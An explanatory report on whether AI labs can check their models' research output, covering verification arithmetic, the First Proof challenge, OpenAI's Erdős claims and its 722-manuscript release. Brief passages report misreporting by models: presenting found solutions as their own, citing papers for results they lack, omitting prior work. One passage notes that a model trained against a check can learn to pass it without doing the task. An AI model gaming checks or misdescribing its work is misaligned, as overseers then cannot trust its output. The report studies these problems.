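# Whether AI labs can check the research their own AI systems produce

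## What a lab needs in order to check its own AI's work

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use their large language models to do research. The models write proofs, run experiments, produce software and study the safety of other models, sometimes faster than staff can read the results. For example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once in October 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A lab's validation capacity is its ability to judge, with the people, tools and time it has, whether such output is correct, new and accurately described.

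Suppose a lab's model writes a forty-page paper in a branch of number theory. The lab employs a few mathematicians, but none has worked in that branch. The prose is clear, the references look right, and the introduction explains why the result matters. Two employees read the paper, follow the outline, find nothing wrong and approve it. A month after publication, a specialist writes to say that the lemma on page 19 fails in a case everybody in the field knows about. The reviewers were careful, but without experience in the field they had no way to tell this paper from a sound one.

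The labs know about the problem. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems, that in such specialised domains "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". An escaped error is one that passes internal review and reaches publication. The number of escaped errors a lab should expect depends first on what its reviewers have to judge.

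### Correctness, faithfulness, novelty and importance

Judging correctness means checking whether each step of a proof follows, whether the code computes what it should, and whether the data support the conclusion. This takes someone who knows the field's common pitfalls, and usually the means to redo part of the work. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, lists mathematical consistency and reproducible experiments for physics, laboratory tests for biology, and clinical trials for medicine, so checking can take anywhere from an afternoon to years. A model may produce a derivation or a data analysis within moments. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a researcher who wants to rely on it may still have to read the original sources, reproduce the result or consult another expert, which is slow even when the output is sound. The same paper warns that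 models can lead researchers into fields beyond their expertise, which is how the number theory paper came about.

In mathematics, a tool called Lean takes away much of this labour. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. Translating a statement and its proof from ordinary mathematical prose into such a language is called formalisation. The translator breaks the argument into steps small enough for the computer to check mechanically, and a single bad step makes the check fail, however persuasive the prose was. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* illustrates the need for this with the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which states that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott claimed a proof in 2013, had to repair it, and ended up with an argument of more than 500 pages, which was not formally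 verified until November 2026. However, Lean certifies only the formal statement. If the translator adds a condition that no number satisfies, the theorem becomes trivially true and the computer accepts it.

A check is faithful if the thing checked (a formal statement, a script or a test) matches what the write-up claims. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) treats faithfulness as a question of whether the AI correctly translated the theorem into a formal statement, or the analysis plan into a script. Code can pass the tests its author saw and still not meet the requirement. Numbers can be mismatched in a similar way. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents (systems that plan and carry out a project on their own) and found that most unsupported numbers were real values reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. A reviewer who only searches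 the agent's files for such a number will find it and miss the error, so the reviewer has to trace each number to the result it is supposed to describe. This takes patience and complete records more than deep expertise. Software can do part of the tracing. The checker in *Beyond fabrication* was seldom wrong about the claims it certified, but most of the claims it failed to certify were also traceable, so a person has to check the uncertified claims by hand. A lab is better placed to do this than a journal's referee because it has the scripts, logs and failed runs.

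None of that helps with novelty, because Lean will also accept a proof that is forty years old. A novelty check searches the literature for the result, but finding nothing proves little, since the same idea may exist under another name in a neighbouring field. Databases and search models help. Someone who has read the last few years of papers in the area may recognise a known idea in minutes, while a generalist can search for days without knowing when to stop. After OpenAI announced a set of results in August 2026, specialists told Scientific American that two of the most exciting drew on recent ideas without properly citing them.

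Importance is harder to judge. In *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* (2026), the political scientist Ryan Briggs expects software to take over much of the work of certifying technical correctness, but expects replication on new data to remain slow because it involves the real world. He calls picking out the best work "irreducibly about values". No tool settles which work is best, and researchers in a field may need years to agree. A lab still has to judge importance to decide which outputs deserve experts' scarce time, and as a company it has an obvious interest in finding its own results important.

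Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) arrived at a similar list in *AI for Auto-Research* by surveying AI research systems up to June 2026. They concluded that these systems are far less reliable at verifying whether work is "novel, faithful, executable, and scientifically meaningful" than at producing it.

### Polish as evidence of care

A reviewer who cannot judge the substance of a paper tends to judge its surface instead. This used to be a poor method, but it had some basis. A coherent manuscript took a lot of work to prepare, so it was a weak signal of effort and selectivity, according to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026). Briggs adds that a paper's existence once showed that its author thought the question worth checking.

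Good writing is evidence of sound research only while careless authors find it harder to produce than careful ones do. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of sound papers and 30% of faulty ones read well. Seeing that a paper reads well then triples a reviewer's odds that it is sound. If a model writes every paper, and 99% of both kinds read well, the quality of the prose no longer changes those odds. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) includes the same mechanism in an economic model of peer review, where output that is hard to produce helps to screen for quality, and easier production lets weaker researchers imitate stronger ones.

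There is evidence that by 2024 the signal had already failed in papers written with a model's help, though it still held in papers written without one. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. They estimated from the vocabulary of the abstracts which papers a language model had helped to write. They scored the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a stand-in for quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of a model's help, but with a lower chance among papers that had them. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

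Complexity is a rough measure of polish, and the study does not establish cause. Referees who recognise and dislike machine prose would produce much the same pattern. The data end in June 2024 and cover people who used a model as an aid. The problem is probably worse inside a lab, because a single model writes up sound and faulty results in the same confident style.

### How many errors escape

A little arithmetic shows how the volume of output bears on all this. Let N be the number of outputs and p the share of them that is faulty. Let c be the coverage, meaning the share of outputs that receive a real check before publication, and d the detection rate, meaning the share of faulty outputs, among those checked, that the check catches. Then:

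**escaped errors = N × p × (1 − c × d)**

The product c × d is the chance that a faulty output both receives a check and fails it. If 10 of 100 outputs are faulty, coverage is 80% and the detection rate is 70%, then 8 of the faulty outputs reach a reviewer, who catches 5.6 of them on average. The 2.4 that the reviewer misses and the 2 that nobody checks add up to 4.4 escaped errors.

If the model produces ten times as much while the reviewers' hours stay the same, they still check 80 outputs, so coverage falls to 8%. There are now 100 faulty outputs, of which the reviewers see eight and again catch 5.6, so 94.4 escape. Output has grown tenfold, but escaped errors have grown more than twentyfold because none of the additional outputs were reviewed. *The Generative AI Gold Rush* describes the same effect as a "verification multiplier", in which k times as many manuscripts and a fixed supply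 of reviewers leave each manuscript with roughly 1/k as much attention.

| Case | N | p | c | d | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10% | 80% | 70% | 4.4 |
| Ten times the output, same reviewer hours | 1,000 | 10% | 8% | 70% | 94.4 |
| As above, with reviewers who miss nothing | 1,000 | 10% | 8% | 100% | 92.0 |
| As above, with a tool that checks every output | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 70% | 30.0 |
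| As above, with 8% coverage and a model that errs a tenth as often | 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 70% | 9.4 |

When coverage is this low, hiring better reviewers barely reduces the number of errors that escape. Wider coverage and a more reliable model both help a great deal. But at the original error rate, getting back to 4.4 escaped errors from 1,000 outputs would require c × d to reach 95.6%, so the lab would have to check nearly every output and catch nearly every error.

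These figures rest on the assumptions that the share of faulty work stays the same as output grows, every fault counts equally, and reviewers choose what to read at random. They also depend on each check taking the same time and raising no false alarms, and on the lab correcting or withholding whatever reviewers catch. Real labs will depart from these assumptions, sometimes with better results and sometimes with worse. Reviewers who can guess which outputs are risky will catch more faults than those who choose at random. But a model that moves into unfamiliar fields may make more mistakes where staff are least able to see them. The detection rate also differs by type of fault, since a mathematician may catch most broken lemmas but few missing citations. Researchers measure the detection rate by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

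The result depends most on the assumption that the lab publishes everything. If the lab released only the 80 outputs its reviewers had checked, it would publish 2.4 errors and leave the other 920 outputs unreleased.

### Whether checking can keep up

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) that the share of AI output that people check tends to fall as output rises, in research and elsewhere. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. This creates what they call the measurability gap between what AI agents can carry out and what people can afford to check. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, each company has a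 reason to ship the output unchecked, because it keeps the gains and passes much of the risk to others.

They also expect there to be fewer capable checkers, because people learn to judge work by doing routine work first, and AI is taking over that routine work. Meanwhile, senior experts are turning their knowledge into training data for systems that may replace them. They think using a second AI as the checker is a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because an author and an auditor with the same background share the same blind spots.

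The cost of producing a paper has fallen sharply. Kong and colleagues cite one system that generated complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. At an ordinary conference, the number of reviewers can grow with the number of submissions because people who submit papers can also review them. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) reports that submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and that more than 20,000 reviewers handled the 2025 round, or close to one reviewer per paper. A paper by a lab's model adds to the reviewing work without adding a human reviewer.

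Still, Catalini and colleagues' argument is a theoretical model, and it assumes that verification costs fall slowly. They cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but this does not measure anyone's skill at checking. They also describe counteracting forces, including tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can process quickly, and AI-driven practice that trains new experts faster.

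The opposing view rests on the common experience that recognising a good solution is easier than finding one. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the case in 2022 in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Most computer scientists believe that for large classes of problems, a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. For research, Leike pointed to an experiment in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. A paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time.

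That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If committees accept about a quarter of submissions, two committees choosing independently at random would agree on about 62.5% of them. Committees that agree may also both be wrong, because the same well-presented mistake can persuade them both. And conference reviewers judge whether a paper deserves a place, which takes much less scrutiny than certifying that it contains no errors.

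Leike himself named exceptions. Work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and so may code that the reviewer dares not run, which could be quicker to rewrite from scratch. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with doing them. A finished Sudoku takes seconds to check. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own, and checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. A new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Research includes all these kinds of work, so a general rule about whether checking or doing is easier will be of limited use to a lab.

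Wei more usefully observes that people can move a task along this scale by preparing for it. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests takes effort once and makes every later check easier. Formal proof is the strongest example. Quanta Magazine reports that agents at Anthropic took 11 days in September 2026 to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that the company could do it in 30 hours by November. As recently as that May, a paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks had turned out to be full of errors. In this one area, the effort needed to check work has fallen about as fast as the effort needed to produce it, which we would not expect if human checking were a permanent bottleneck.

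Outside mathematics, the hope is to divide the checking between models and people. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observed that a person struggles to find the subtle bugs in a large code base but can fairly easily judge whether a bug that a model points out is real. A lab could thus let models search for errors and have people confirm them, though this works only for the errors that the model reports. If the lab also uses the check to train the model, a capable model can learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. The Qwen Team, which develops language models at Alibaba, concludes in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that for coding agents reliable verification has become harder than generation, and that no fixed check stays effective as the model improves. The team did get better results from checks designed for particular kinds of task, so its finding is a reason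 to keep rebuilding the checks rather than abandon them.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with his colleague Paul Christiano to whether verification is generally easy. If it is, he says, delegating work to AI is generally workable. Christiano's side has a practical reply to many of the awkward examples: whoever delegates can refuse any output that is hard to check and ask for a clearer one. That reply is fair if the lab is willing to leave those 920 papers unused.

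Records that labs already keep, or could keep, would help show whether checking AI research depends on human time or can be automated. If it depends on human time, staff hours per properly checked output will stay roughly level as the tools improve, unread work will pile up, and outsiders will find most of the errors after publication. If it can be automated, those hours will fall while the share of errors caught holds steady, and most corrections will come before release. The hours have to include the time people spend on the AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI in scholarly publishing, notes that faster reviews are useful only when the human work of verifying them and settling disagreements does not grow at the same rate.

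Labs can directly test the claim about shared blind spots. Suppose that two AI reviewers, each with a detection rate of 70%, read all 1,000 outputs in the example. If their misses are unrelated, 9 of the 100 faulty outputs get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 30 do, and the second reviewer catches nothing new. A lab can find out where its reviewers fall between these two cases by planting errors in its own model's papers, giving the papers to one reviewer built on the same model and another built on a different model, and comparing which errors each one misses.

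## OpenAI's first claims in mathematics, October 2025 to May 2026

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced solutions to ten supposedly open mathematical problems that other people had already solved. Later, in a public challenge, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had to judge their models' proofs before they could see the answers. In May 2026 OpenAI asked outside specialists to check a proof before announcing it.

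### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (quoted in Olson, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, 2025). He added that the model had made progress on eleven more, and colleagues repeated the claim.

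Bloom objected at once. According to The Decoder, he explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and the researchers admitted their mistake.

Checking whether the solutions were correct would not have caught this, because they were other mathematicians' finished work. The missing step was to check whether each of the ten problems had already been solved, or to ask Bloom what his label meant. The two press accounts differ on how the mistake happened. Olson writes that the model copied answers from the internet and presented them as its own. According to The Decoder, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still wrote that it had "found solutions", which can mean proving a theorem or locating a paper that proves it.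 If so, the search was sound but the announcement misdescribed it, which is a failure of faithfulness as well as of novelty.

Later claims about Erdős problems were more careful. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains a Lean proof by the AI system Aristotle and describes the problem as solved "with no prior literature found as of the date of this writing". This claims only that a search had found no earlier work by that date, so it would still be true if a reader later pointed out an older paper.

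### First Proof

The next test was harder to pass by searching. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own research, in fields from stochastic analysis to symplectic geometry. The eleven mathematicians had answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had not published the proofs. They posted the questions on 5 February 2026 and kept their proofs encrypted until the end of 13 February. They set no formal marking scheme, because a question can have several valid proofs and only an expert can tell whether a new one works. Instead, mathematicians discussed the entries on a public forum.

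OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems one minute after the deadline. Six days later it wrote that its attempts at problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 had a high chance of being correct. It had at first thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct too, but withdrew that judgement after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. It described several other attempts as still under review.

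OpenAI was open about how it had produced the answers. James Lee, a researcher at the company, tried the problems on a model still in training. The model solved problems 9 and 10 first, and by OpenAI's estimate at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising earlier. After experts commented on some of the proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify them. They also passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for verification and formatting. For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts themselves, so OpenAI's score depends partly on their judgement. First Proof's guidelines ruled out human help with mathematical ideas, and telling a model which strategy to retry comes close to that. OpenAI conceded that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

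Google DeepMind was stricter about autonomy. It entered Aletheia, the research agent it also used in its sweep of the Erdős problems. According to *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), the team copied the questions in unchanged and ran two versions of the agent, A and B, on different underlying models. It then gave each answer to Gemini 3 Deep Think, with a fixed instruction to act as a journal referee and mark the answer correct, fixable or wrong. Staff altered nothing. Neither version gave an answer to problems 1, 3, 4 or 6, because the agent reported that it had found no solution, it ran out of time or, in one case, the AI referee rejected the result. The team had designed Aletheia to hold back in this way because it thought many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones.

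At 11:07 on the evening of the deadline, the team emailed the organisers its answers and its own verdict on each. The email is unusual because it records what a lab believed about its model's work before it could compare the answers with the official ones. Wider consultation later changed several of the verdicts.

| Answer | The lab's first view | View after wider expert review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, problem 2 | Likely correct | Incorrect |
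| Aletheia A, problem 8 | Correct | Inadequate |
| Aletheia B, problem 8 | Correct | Correct according to five of seven experts |
| Aletheia B, problem 7 | Probably incorrect | Correct, all three experts agreeing |
| Aletheia A, problem 10 | Incorrect | Correct, both experts agreeing |

In that email, DeepMind gave verdicts on nine answers from versions A and B, and three of those verdicts turned out to be wrong. It had accepted one faulty proof and rejected two good answers.

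Problem 7 is to determine whether a certain kind of symmetry group can be the fundamental group of a particular kind of manifold. Shmuel Weinberger, who set it, had listed it as an open problem in a 2023 book before he and two colleagues solved it. Version B's answer arrived late, and Feng and colleagues write that they could not validate it, partly because of "limited internal expertise". They guessed that it was wrong because earlier answers of similar complexity had given them reason for caution. The answer was correct, so Aletheia had solved six problems, one more than the verdicts in the email indicated.

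Version A's answer to the same problem really was wrong. It relied on the claim that a space's Euler characteristic, a number that summarises its shape, must be even if a symmetry of order two moves every point of the space. That holds for finite shapes but can fail for infinite ones. The AI referee, which came from the same family of models as the model that wrote the answer, missed this fatal error. It marked the answer fixable, which under its instructions meant that the core approach was sound, and rewrote it. One case cannot show how often this happens. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) later used the answer to test another AI checker. Before the test, the researchers cut a second argument that depended on the first and wrote in an assumption that specialists take for granted, because they expected the checker to be distracted from the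 real flaw otherwise.

On problem 8, quick readings misled the human experts. The problem was to determine whether a certain kind of surface with flat faces in four-dimensional space can always be smoothed while remaining Lagrangian, a geometric property. All three experts who checked version A's answer before the deadline passed it, but on closer reading at least one found it sketchy in important places. Version B's answer satisfied three outside specialists but not a mathematician inside the company, so the team consulted more people. The seven who voted mostly agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a proof with a vague step could count as publishable after minor revisions, which was DeepMind's definition of correct.

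The other changes had simpler causes. Version A's answer to problem 10 was rejected because of a miscommunication between one expert and the lead author. Version B's answer to problem 5, which nobody had read by the deadline, used an outdated meaning of a technical term. Reviewers judged that it had answered a different question, and they did not check its proof further.

The problem setters' comments show why specialists catch errors that careful generalists miss. The setters had tried the questions on public models just before releasing them, and several knew that a proof had to fail before they found the faulty line. For problem 2, Paul Nelson needed a single function that works for every member of a large family. Some of the models' proofs let the function change from one member to the next, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. The best attempt, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro,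 correctly reduced the question to showing that a certain integral is not zero. It then tried to make choices that would keep the quantity inside the integral constant. Nelson pointed out that this fails even in the simplest case, where the integral is a classical object called a Gauss sum. Knowing that, he looked for and found the first step that claimed more than is generally true.

Nikhil Srivastava dismissed an attempt at problem 4 for a similar reason. The attempt never used the fact that the polynomials have only real roots, and the result is false without that condition. Weinberger knew of an example showing that no proof of a certain type can work for problem 7.

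Even First Proof did not entirely remove the problem of telling whether an answer was new. The public models' best answer to problem 10 was better than the one written by Tamara Kolda, who set the problem. But she then searched for a short technical phrase and found the model's main idea in an existing paper, which the model had not cited.

As of November 2026, OpenAI was credited with about five correct answers and DeepMind's Aletheia with six, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The two scores are hard to compare. OpenAI's staff intervened while its system was working, whereas DeepMind's experts looked only at finished answers, but DeepMind also counted the better of two answers to each problem. OpenAI also left more for outsiders to check. It published ten attempts, about half of them wrong or unresolved, while Aletheia gave no answer to four problems,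 so nobody had to spend time on those.

### The unit-distance proof

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. With unit spacing, nine points in a line give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős used a suitably scaled grid to get about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. This exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that the exponent for the best arrangements does too. The model proved that for infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

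The construction starts from a lattice, a regular array of points, in a space with f complex coordinates. Each lattice point has many others exactly one unit away from it in every coordinate. The construction keeps only the points inside a bounded region, then takes one coordinate of each, which gives a set of points in the plane with many pairs at unit distance. As f increases, the number of points and the number of pairs both grow exponentially, but the pairs grow fast enough that their number stays above the number of points raised to a fixed power greater than 1.

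The hard part is finding lattices with enough of these steps. The model built them from number fields, which extend the ordinary fractions. It let the fields grow in complexity while keeping the relevant primes fixed, whereas previous constructions did the reverse. The model showed that suitable fields exist by using 1960s work by Golod and Shafarevich, which algebraic number theorists know well. OpenAI therefore needed number theorists to check a result in geometry.

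Two OpenAI researchers, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, approached Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich construction. Litt soon convinced himself that the proof was correct. He signed the companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), with Noga Alon, Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Will Sawin, Arul Shankar, Jacob Tsimerman, Victor Wang and Melanie Matchett Wood. The paper contains its own complete proof, followed by separate comments from each of the nine mathematicians.

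They checked the argument and also improved it. Sawin saw that one prime was enough where the model had used many, and the group switched to a type of field that is easier to handle. The resulting proof is a few pages long. Their worked example gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which Sawin then raised to 0.014 in a follow-up, *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). He also explained why the method runs into serious obstacles on two related problems. Tsimerman, who had once tried to build a counterexample himself, said people had avoided this route because there are many ways to set up the construction and it is hard to keep one's intuition while trying them.

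However, the nine signatures do not represent nine independent checks of the proof. Gowers, who won a Fields Medal, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail, and commented instead on what the result implied about AI. Bloom and Alon mostly discussed the problem's history and importance. Confidence in the proof rested mainly on the members of the group who knew the number theory.

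That confidence proved justified in June 2026, when *Beyond the Library* (2026) reported a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that takes only two earlier theorems as given. The people who wrote the Lean version compared their statements of those theorems with the original sources by hand. A separate formalisation by the Aleph Prover system relies on the same two theorems.

Wood, one of the outside mathematicians, also noted that the model's write-up did not properly cite closely related ideas in the literature. She told Scientific American, for *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that this would be "professional malpractice" in a person who knew those results. OpenAI published the companion paper alongside the proof, so readers learned about the earlier work on the same day as the result. In October, by contrast, Bloom had to correct the company in public after it had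 made its claim.

The nine reviewers could confirm that the theorem was true, but they had to rely on OpenAI for the claim that the model had found the proof on its own. Scientific American reports that no outside expert saw the model's original output, only an edited version of its reasoning. Wood also observed that a success like this does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős problems, and the outsiders reviewed the answer the company brought them. Terence Tao had made a similar point about the field in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

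### The cost of checking before an announcement

According to Scientific American, about two weeks passed between the model's result and the announcement. The delay was small for a problem that had been open for 80 years, and it gave OpenAI a shorter proof and credible endorsements. The mathematicians bore the larger burden. Litt quickly convinced himself that the proof was correct, then spent much of the following weekend working on possible improvements because the problem interested him.

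Several features of this result made such help easy to get. Alon thought it fair to say that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had considered the problem, so specialists wanted to read the answer. The problem's fame also made it much easier to check that the result was new, because a published solution could hardly have gone unnoticed. A month earlier Bloom had listed the problem among his top ten Erdős problems, this time as a considered judgement about what remained unsolved. The proof drew on a recognisable body of theory, so OpenAI knew whom to ask. The final argument was also short, and Wang thought people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer.

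The second round of First Proof, in June 2026, better shows how much work it takes for reviewers to read everything the models produce. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and got 39 answers, each at most 12 pages long. Recruiting 30 referees, three for each problem, took several rounds of invitations. The referees met at Harvard for two days and graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. At least two referees graded each answer, and an editorial board then settled on a single verdict.

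The organisers also dealt with the ambiguity that had divided the experts on problem 8. If a proof had a gap, the answer needed only minor revisions when the referee was so sure a competent mathematician could repair it that nobody would need to check the repair. Otherwise it needed major revisions.

The referees' reports help explain why this work is slow. The AI answers tended to explain the routine parts of an argument in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps, sometimes calling them standard. Some answers cited papers for results that those papers did not contain. The reviewer then has to reconstruct the difficult step or read the cited paper.

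An organised event with outside funding can manage 30 referees for 39 answers. At the same ratio, OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 would have needed about 555 referees.

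## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts online, all produced by a model the public could not use. Within 24 hours it withdrew three because of one wrong sign, and within three days it had revised another 14. Fewer than half came with a Lean proof of the main result, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems.

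### The manuscripts and the checks behind them

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, according to its 21 September notice, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. By 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI wrote that the pace had surprised its mathematicians. The 722 manuscripts were released 39 days after training began, so even if the model had been writing since the first day, it would have averaged more than 18 a day. No ordinary mathematics department could read that many closely.

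*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the published papers fall into 372 families of results. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. By contrast, the Navier–Stokes proof had taken 10,000 agents and millions of dollars in computing, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

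By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solutions to special cases of another 27% (about 100). Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

One of the model's papers, 199 pages long, concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, then still open, states that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a sliver near the edge that narrows higher up the strip. The paper rules out every zero with a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, there are also none in the matching region at the opposite edge, so a quarter of the strip is now known to be empty. Another paper, 62 pages long,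 deals with Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions.

Two results did not come from the standard procedure. One is the zeta paper, which a person edited for readability. The other is a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a prize problem in geometry, for a special class of shapes called CM abelian varieties.

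The most dependable check was Lean. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, OpenAI had formalised 300 of the 719 top-line results that remained after the withdrawals, or about 42%. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean check of the zeta result was separately replicated, and that the result's formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function. But they add that by 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the problems they were meant to express.

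In August OpenAI had applied a higher standard to a much smaller release. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, staff wrote that they had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and that "we take responsibility for their correctness". A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. OpenAI did not repeat that commitment in its October announcement. It promised instead to add formal proofs as it obtained them, and to pay for workshops and conferences where people would work towards understanding the major results. OpenAI therefore expected understanding to come largely after publication, and partly from outsiders.

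### One wrong sign and three lost papers

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that two others used.

One of the three withdrawn papers is "Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds". An abelian eightfold is a shape with eight complex dimensions on which points can be added together. Weil classes describe features of such shapes, and the Hodge conjecture predicts that these features come from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations. Such work requires keeping track of many signs, each +1 or −1, that record, for instance, whether an operation preserves or reverses an orientation.

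A single sign error can invalidate a proof. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a construction works only if s × 5 − 5 is zero. An author who records s as +1 finds that the two terms cancel. If s is really −1, the quantity is −10, and every later step that relies on it being zero is unjustified. The manuscript then doesn't prove the theorem, though the theorem may still be true.

A sign error like this is hard to see because the surrounding prose is the same whichever sign is right. To catch it, a reader has to recompute s from the definitions or know an example in which the construction cannot work. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error before publication.

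The two dependent papers show why it is not enough to check each manuscript by itself. A referee who read only one of them could have found every step correct and still approved a paper that relied on an unsupported result. OpenAI's release contains other chains of dependent papers. Leech and colleagues report that the paper on Hilbert's tenth problem relies on two other new results from the release, and that no one had confirmed either by 10 October. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of being right. At least four other papers in the release cite the zeta result, but the risk there is lower because that result has a Lean proof.

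The withdrawn paper on Weil classes is dated 18 September, so OpenAI apparently had it for 18 days before releasing it. The version of the Hilbert paper that Leech and colleagues discuss is dated 6 October, the day of the release, which left almost no time for anyone to read it first. Yet the fatal error that came to light less than a day after publication was in the older group of papers.

Knowing who found the mistake would help in judging OpenAI's review process. If an employee or another model found it, OpenAI could probably have run the same check before publishing. If an outside specialist found it, the company lacked either that specialist's expertise or the time the specialist had. A lab that publishes corrections could record how it learned of each error, and so also track how many errors its own staff catch.

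### The fourteen revisions

According to the Chinese financial outlet 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), OpenAI's 14 revisions to the other papers included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions, clearer dependencies on other papers, and a correction to one outdated citation.

Some of these changes would matter more than others to someone using the results. An outdated citation is usually harmless. A repaired proof leaves the theorem as it was, so a mathematician who had already relied on the theorem can continue to do so. A corrected statement is more serious because it replaces an earlier claim, and any work that used that claim needs to be rechecked. A missing assumption can be just as serious if a reader applies the theorem to a case it does not cover.

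A Lean proof does not necessarily prevent such revisions. Signal Desk's figure of 300 counts top-line results, meaning the main theorem of a manuscript. An author may prove that theorem and then remark that the same method gives a stronger result. If nobody formalises the remark, the manuscript still carries a Lean proof, but Lean has not checked the stronger result. A reader who sees one label for the whole paper could easily trust both results.

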